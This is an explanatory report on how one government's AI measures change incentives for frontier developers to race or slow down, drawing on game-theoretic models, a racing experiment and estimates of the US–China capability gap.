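# How Unilateral Government Action Affects Cooperation and Racing Among AI Developers

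## What unilateral government action is, and what it means for developers to race

Unilateral government action on artificial intelligence (AI) is a measure that one government takes without first agreeing on it with the other governments it affects. Such measures can include passing or repealing safety laws, limiting chip sales, pressuring a single supplier, and holding back the release of a new model. They affect competition because AI companies watch one another closely, and so do states. A measure that changes how fast one country's companies can move also changes what their rivals gain by speeding up or by spending more on safety.

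The companies in this report are frontier developers, which build the most capable general AI models of their time. They race when they develop faster, or with less safety work, than they would if their rivals had to keep to the same pace. A company that would move just as fast without competitors is not racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a narrower definition, under which an actor races when its main aim is to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as able as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. By that definition they saw no race in 2025, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and talent still moved between laboratories and countries. The broader definition also covers a company that drops a month of testing because a competitor is about to release a product, whether or not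 the company is aiming for AGI.

### Acting alone, acting together, and a company's own restraint

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, called for "pacing", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, a company can act by itself, for example by giving outside evaluators the access an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries can agree on common standards and speed limits, though they would need government support for the forms of coordination that are legally difficult. Third, governments can coordinate with rival governments, above all China's.

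A unilateral government measure falls between these steps. It can bind every company in a country, which no company's promise can do, but it does not bind companies abroad. A measure that a government agrees with industry is still unilateral if no other government is party to it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such case, in which White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 and settled on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The hotline for AI incidents that the United States set up that autumn is not unilateral, because China is also party to it.

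In June 2026, Anthropic said that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, and that a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced laboratories in several countries, each able to check the others (Quartz, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of AI companies then signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, also citing competitive pressure (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). US laboratories and policymakers similarly fear that China will take the lead if America slows alone.

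The two fears call for different remedies. A government can impose a common rule, a limit that binds all its companies, which removes the advantage any one of them would gain by cheating. No higher authority can do the same for governments. A single law can therefore end a race between domestic companies while still being a one-sided concession to other countries.

### The competitors at the end of 2026

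*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three companies competing at the US frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which compete with one another as fiercely as with the Americans. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a strong model in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Washington can reach most of the leading models by dealing with three firms, while Beijing has no comparably short list of firms to deal with.

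The gap between the best American and Chinese models is small on one popular measure, the website Arena, where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. In the week to 22 November, a Google model led with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site. On the Elo scale, a 39-point gap means that voters would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100. Because votes measure preference rather than ability, the gap on hard technical work may well be wider.

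Other states also want to compete. President Putin said on 26 November that Russia must revise its national strategy to gain a leading position (Xinhua, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进*, 2026). Most theory still assumes two players, the United States and China, because they hold most of the computing power and talent.

Governments take part in AI races to varying degrees. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) reports simulation games of AI competition that produced races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies alone arose especially where states gave developers broad freedom and ignored the risks. Government inaction therefore also shapes the race, although this report uses "action" only for measures that governments take.

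### Kinds of unilateral action

The table sorts measures by what a government does, but one measure can fall under two headings. For example, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order both controlled a release and put heavy pressure on a single company.

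| Kind of action | Example | Whose incentives it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing one's own developers | A country bars its companies from building AI above a set capability while other countries carry on | Its own developers, who lose the reward for speed; foreign rivals, who see an opening |
| Removing rules | The US president revoked the 2023 executive order on AI safety in January 2025 | Its own developers, who may now drop safety work that the rules had required |
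| Restricting a rival's inputs | The United States requires a licence for sales of its most advanced AI chips to China | The rival's developers, and chipmakers in both countries |
| Pressing a single company | In 2026 the US government turned a supply chain risk designation, which shuts a supplier out of defence work, on a domestic developer | That company, and competitors that want the same contracts |
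| Controlling releases | The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 | The model's developer, and rivals whose models stay on sale |
| Making an offer of restraint | The Soviet Union halted its nuclear tests in 1958 and called on the United States and Britain to follow | The rival government |

### Why safety is partly a shared good

A company that moves faster keeps the profit from its speed, but a catastrophe from its model can harm everyone. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply this to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant domains. They treat loss of control over such a system as a harm shared by the developer and its rival.

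A hypothetical example shows how this distorts a company's choice. Suppose that skipping a safety test earns a developer $2 billion but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion, roughly the scale at which Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, according to Martin in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Its own expected loss is then $1 billion, so it profits from skipping the test, even though the expected loss to the world is $8 billion after counting the developer's gain.

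Not all safety work is like this. Customers pay for reliable products, and a company that guards its models against theft protects its own property. Responsible practices can also help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This is a chief executive's account of his own firm, but the mechanism is plausible, and where it operates, competition can raise safety spending.

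Racing does not always hurt the developers who race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice always earns more within the round. Each player can expect 59 points if both always choose safe development, or 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding catastrophe if both always choose unsafe development. These totals are equal when the risk of catastrophe is 9/68, or about 13%. Below that level, both players do better by racing, so there is no dilemma. In this game, a catastrophe affects only the player who took the risk. If either player's catastrophe wiped out both, and the two risks were independent, the break-even level would fall to about 7% each. Much of the disagreement over AI policy is about whether the real risk is above or below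 such a level.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In this example, two countries, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each pair in the tables below. The numbers in the first table come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who use them to present the case for racing before arguing against it.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
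| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Now suppose A passes a law that slows its own developers, and B sees this. B can get 3 by holding back or 4 by racing, so it races, and A's payoff drops from 2 to 0. This is why people usually object that a one-sided moratorium would give China the advantage.

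Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that the prisoner's dilemma misdescribes a race to superintelligence. Such a race could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy at home, so even a state that expected to win should prefer that nobody ran. They propose an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
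| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each country does best by matching the other. If both expect a race, both race and get 1, and neither can do better by changing course alone. A's law now has a different result. B sees that A has held back and does the same, because holding back gets it 10 and racing gets it only 2. A's payoff rises from 1 to 10. Even before any law, B needs little trust in A, because holding back is the better bet if B thinks the chance that A will hold back is above one in nine.

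That low threshold comes from the generous 10 in the table, and a small change in assumptions raises it a great deal. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma also carries a 15% chance of catastrophe whenever anyone races, the figure that Roussel and colleagues use, and that catastrophe means a loss of 4 for each country, as much as winning is worth. Racing against a country that holds back now yields 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 4 = 2.8, slightly less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma has narrowly become an assurance game. Mutual racing yields 1.1 and holding back alone yields −0.6, so B would have to be about 89% sure that A will hold back before doing the same on trust. Removing that uncertainty through a binding law is the main thing a unilateral act can achieve that good intentions cannot, but it works only if B can see that the law is real and will last.

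The outcome then depends on how each government weighs catastrophe against defeat, and governments may weigh them differently. Roussel and colleagues find a region of their model, called Subversion, where the leading country prefers to pause but the country behind prefers to race because it sees a small chance of overtaking. In that region, a pause by the leader fails even though the leader has judged its own interest correctly. In May 2026, Roussel and colleagues thought the room for a stable moratorium was still limited but growing as fear of losing control spread.

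Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a more hopeful result by lowering two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, since a lead may not bring domination, and the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint against a rival that holds back and better against one that races. Their stronger argument is that a country that races may convince its rival that it must race too, and so cause the contest it feared.

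Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves an assurance game. A government unsure which game it is in can therefore prepare for the prisoner's dilemma, the harder of the two, with inspections and penalties for cheating, without reducing cooperation.

### The security dilemma

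In both tables, each side knows what the other wants. Governments have to infer this from the other side's actions, and defensive actions are easy to misread. Jervis (1978) gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that when a state makes itself safer, it often makes other states less safe, even if it doesn't mean to. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also seize any rival's trade and colonies.

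The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not notice it. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful tends to assume that others know it too, and so reads their objections as proof of hostility. Jervis quotes Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who told the Senate in 1949 that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should recall the biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues. He also cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but left out the case where neither did, and it recommended building.

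AI measures that one government considers defensive can easily look aggressive to another. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead of China and calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models. On that view, limits on chip sales are defensive. Katzke and Futerman observe that American advocates of using AI for "robust military superiority" give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. If China then began a crash programme to catch up, Washington would see a sign of aggression in what Beijing considered a defensive step.

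Jervis held that the security dilemma eases when others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence is easier than attack. The first condition is hard to meet with AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They suggest common standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

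When each side would cooperate if it expected the other to, Jervis recommended inspection and splitting one large bargain into many small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. He also thought that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before arming. For AI, this suggests that a government with a comfortable lead can risk showing restraint first, and that doing so is hardest when the two sides are level. But reassurance suits only a rival that is actually afraid. British governments in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited grievances and tried to satisfy them. Jervis thought this policy was well designed for a Germany that wanted only security.

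## How competition changes what a developer spends on safety and speed

Safety work uses time, staff and computing power that a developer could spend on making its models more capable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off that work on AI races still cites. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

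A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. When µ is high, a team gains little by skimping on safety, and when µ is close to zero, every team drops all precautions. The table below applies the paper's formulas with µ = 1.5.

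| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. More rivals raise it because a team's corner-cutting hurts it only if it wins, and each of five equal teams has a one-in-five chance of winning. But if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

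Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams can take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. If everyone knows the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability and enmity is 1, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.3 below the leader's. To make that unattractive, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.75, which means a 25% chance.

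### When a rule against unsafe work helps

In that model, each team chooses once, but Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, studied a race of many rounds to find out when a regulator should step in. Developers earn some revenue in each round, and the first to finish wins a much larger prize. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move s times as fast. They also risk a setback that wipes out their earnings, which has probability p if they never take precautions. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than act with perfect rationality, and the researchers calculated which behaviour spreads through a population of 100.

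When the end of the race is near, the prize matters far more than the revenue, and the outcome depends on two thresholds. If both developers in a pair are safe, they share the prize. If both are unsafe, they share it s times sooner, but each loses its half with probability p. The pair therefore does better with safe development when s(1 − p) < 1, or p > 1 − 1/s. But safe developers also meet unsafe ones, who take the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads only when p > 1 − 1/(3s).

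If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions without any rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off working safely but end up working unsafely, so a rule helps. Below 33%, they do better by taking the risk, and a rule would make them worse off. As more developers join the race, the middle range grows until the top range disappears, because at least one competitor is then likely to work unsafely and win.

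When the end of the race is far off, steady revenue matters more to developers than the prize for winning. They then tend to act safely even where taking some risks would make them better off. Han and colleagues suggest that regulators should encourage risk-taking in these cases by monitoring less.

The advice against regulating low-risk races depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues average the benefits over the developers. They also modeled setbacks that harm other competitors, which did not change the thresholds for short races, but they do not count harm to the public. A 30% risk of a disaster that killed bystanders would therefore still fall in the range where they think regulation is harmful. Counting those deaths would lower the 33% threshold, perhaps by a lot.

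### When two rivals can slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper that September, shortly after Amodei called for pacing.

Two companies each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The frontier is the capability of whichever company is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs if none has happened yet, can grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

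A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both companies' profits grow when they advance together. The companies discount future profits at rate r.

Suppose the companies are level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they both advance at speed g. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β) with no hazard, and this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) for each unit of current profit. If they race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but the companies face the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh reduce it to an "effective hazard" λ, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Racing is then worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing together pays at least as much as racing together when

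λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by slowing from speed 1 to speed g. Fudenberg and Koh show racing and pacing as rival outcomes with an example in which α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The example's effective hazard is 0.9, which is above the 0.5 at which the two sides are equal. The other two rows below apply the same formulas to a lower and a higher hazard.

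| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Only pacing |

The equilibrium depends on what each company expects the other to do, as well as on the inequality. At a hazard of 0.9 both companies prefer pacing, but if each expects the other to race, both race. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that is slightly ahead slows down to stay at the threshold, while its rival races until it draws level. If the rival then slows too, both are safe from then on. If it doesn't, the first company has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start.

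Permanent racing stops being an equilibrium only when λ exceeds (1 − g)α, a cutoff that equals 1 in this example. Above it, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two cutoffs, the companies face something like an assurance game, and a government can help by giving each good reason to expect the other to slow.

The companies' starting positions also matter. If they are already well past the threshold, their existing models remain dangerous while safety research catches up, so they would give up growth during a long pause without removing the danger. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, two equally capable companies would pause only if they were less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. In this model, companies that wait too long to pace therefore lose the incentive to do so.

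Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cutoff from 1 to 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough as the companies move past the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

Other theorists doubt that a shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe hits every player, so it cancels out when a player compares its options, and the fear of coming second determines its choice. The disagreement seems to depend on whether one developer's restraint makes a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader reduces the risk by slowing, because the hazard depends on the most capable model. A developer that expects an equally capable rival to keep racing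 has no such reason to slow.

### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag L between building a model and deploying it. The rival can see only deployed models, and only those models produce profits or danger. A company that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can see it. The rival then starts racing too but never closes the gap.

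With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability. At that lag, a cheater builds a lead of about 0.30 units, which makes its profits 36% higher than they would be in a level race. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, but can last even with a long lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

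Poor visibility is also harmful when companies can stop for good. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will quit first.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company, such as staff of the nonprofit METR, because they can reveal its progress before it deploys a model. Armstrong and colleagues find ignorance safer because each team in their model sets its safety level once, so knowing about a rival only shows a team how much safety it must give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to what they see, and the prospect of a response deters cheating. A disclosure rule probably helps most when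 it quickly shows that a company has broken an agreed pace. With no agreement in place, a public ranking of who is a few weeks ahead could lead companies to give up safety to win, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

### How much the prize adds to the race

Gan (2026) quantified these pressures for three competing developers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

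A slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, which makes that level less dangerous, though it also spends longer there. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a developer accepts it. For a single rule covering all developers, the answer is 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. For a developer in a race it is about 8.3 points, which Gan splits into three parts:

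- 0.25 points for the later profits, as under the common rule.
- 0.50 points because the developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan calls this the hazard externality.
- 7.5 points for the contest, meaning the better odds of winning a commercial prize by arriving earlier.

The last part is large because Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the developers' combined final value, and that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. This part disappears under a common rule because all developers arrive together and speed no longer changes their odds.

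| Gan's scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

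The common rule cuts research almost to nothing because smaller cuts buy so little time. Gan's formula for the arrival time T, in months, at research share x is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50%/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At x = 50% this gives 18 months. At x = 25%, the square root is 1.414 and the bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586. That is 2 to the power 1.842, and 12 × 1.842 is 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months.

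A government that wanted to delay a developer by years would have to cut the developer's research far more deeply than the length of the delay suggests, for two reasons. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so halving the computing power for research slows it by only 29%. The developer's total computing power also doubles every six months, so a slower developer does its later research with much more computing power.

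### What one developer's restraint achieves

If one of Gan's three developers adopts the 0.06% share while the other two remain free to choose, those two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained developer, which had contributed a third of the hazard, since the probability would still have fallen to about 61% if its rivals had not slowed at all.

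A milder promise by one developer achieves only a slightly larger fraction of what the same rule for everyone would. If one developer cuts its share to 10%, the others go to 46%, and the probability falls to 68%. That reduction is 30% of what a 10% limit on all three would achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader's capability creates the hazard, so a company that is behind would achieve nothing directly by slowing. Gan assumes that each developer contributes equally to the danger, which makes restraint by any one of them look more useful.

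A rule that covers every developer can also reduce risk less than expected if it requires safety work but does not limit speed. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racers increase capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but with a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. Developers also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability falls to 66%, compared with 63% if their speed did not change. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

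Gan finds that developers would also reach the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No one could get ahead, and each developer's research would advance the whole industry, so the contest and the hazard externality would both disappear. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

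### How far to trust Gan's numbers

Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% probability come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation published in August 2026. Gan also uses its estimate that a strict safety regime would cut the probability to 40% to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan then assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore assumes an 18-month race and calculates how different rules would change it.

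The answer depends heavily on how dangerous the race is. If racing at full speed carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72%. The takeoff period would then last about 48 months instead of 69, according to the arrival formula. The rule would cut the probability of catastrophe to 4%. The reduction in hazard that a racing developer demands to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3 points to 1.7.

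It is also hard to say how much of the damage comes from the contest, because the contest and developers' failure to count all the hazard they add multiply each other's effects. In the 75% scenario, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest closes only 39%. In the 25% scenario, the figures are 69% and 20%.

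If the probability is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, can reproduce the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone push developers beyond a 50% share. Gan notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Those surveys did not cover a full-speed takeoff, so the figures are not directly comparable, but someone who accepts them for this scenario cannot use Gan's estimate of the contest.

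The direction of the results is more robust. With a takeoff period of 36 months instead of 18, the common rule still cuts the probability from 75% to 4%. The model also simplifies by assuming that each developer picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can respond to a rival that pulls ahead, and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

### How people play when a rival cuts corners

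Theorists have to assume how developers respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested such responses in a game played by online recruits, which builds on the model by Han and colleagues. Players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

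A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything. The risk of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
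| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people facing a 90% risk to play Safe more often than people facing a 60% risk, but the difference was negligible, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations) of −0.03. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not.

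The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members played Unsafe somewhat more often than the 60% group (d = 0.34) and the 90% group (d = 0.32), though both differences were only just statistically significant. More notably, participants facing a maximum risk of 90% still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

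The findings about rivals are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. The clearest is that participants copied their opponents. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would play it too were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of playing Unsafe by about 26%, so people who were behind took more risks. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out each participant's first choice of the race. After a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

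Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. Participants also had only £2 at stake, far less than a company's board would, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the copying fits the concern that one company's visible corner-cutting will spread, and it gives some reason to think that visible restraint could spread too.

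### Which pressures a government can change

The table below matches the pressures in these models with measures a government could take alone. Percentages are probabilities of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario, where the probability is 75% with three developers racing. A measure applies only to developers the government can bind.

| What changes | Example of a measure | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
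| The prize for being first | Dividing public contracts among several developers | The risk falls to 49% if the prize shrinks from a half to a quarter of the industry's final value (Gan) |
| The number of rivals | Allowing a merger, or subsidising a new entrant | The risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four (Gan) |
| How visible progress is | Requiring reports on internal models | Quick detection of cheating helps pacing last (Fudenberg and Koh), but knowing exactly who is ahead can increase risk (Armstrong and colleagues) |
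| The hazard a developer bears | Making developers liable for harm they cause | The risk falls to 33% if each developer counts all the hazard it adds (Gan) |
| The speed of safety research | Public funding for safety research | Pacing becomes easier to sustain (Fudenberg and Koh), but racing developers speed up and lose about a quarter to a third of the gain (Gan) |
| Everyone's pace at once | A common rule that limits capability research | The risk falls to 6%, or to 47% if the rule may delay arrival by at most a year (Gan) |

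## When one country slows its own developers

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). The think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

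The argument has four premises:

- The rival will not slow down too.
- The lead is so small that the rival would overtake during the slowdown.
- Being ahead decides the outcome, militarily or economically.
- The rival's models are no safer, so the same danger would simply come from another country.

The conclusion depends on all four. A country with a long lead, for example, could pause and stay ahead, and losing a lead would do little harm if the lead decided nothing.

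### Would China keep going?

Chinese companies would almost certainly keep developing AI if American ones stopped, since they also compete with one another, but that would not amount to a national race to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China does not yet appear determined to run such a race, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible because a government can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence.

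If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies might slow down without wanting to, because they would soon have less to copy. Followers learn from the leader's published methods and products, and some train their models on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. According to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese laboratories. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much it helps them.

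### How many months ahead is the United States?

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates the American lead over China by comparing models' abilities. It uses records of which models solve which tasks to estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. It then finds when American models reached the ability that the best Chinese model has now. In May, CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's ability scores imply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time.

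Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an OpenAI model from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a narrower gap than in 2025. The research group Epoch AI has tracked the gap since 2023 with an index that combines many benchmarks, and scaling01 used preliminary scores on that index to place Moonshot's Kimi K3.

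| Estimate | Chinese models | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | The best at each date since 2023 | Combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields, including two with unpublished tasks | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mathematics, science, software and hacking tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
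| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

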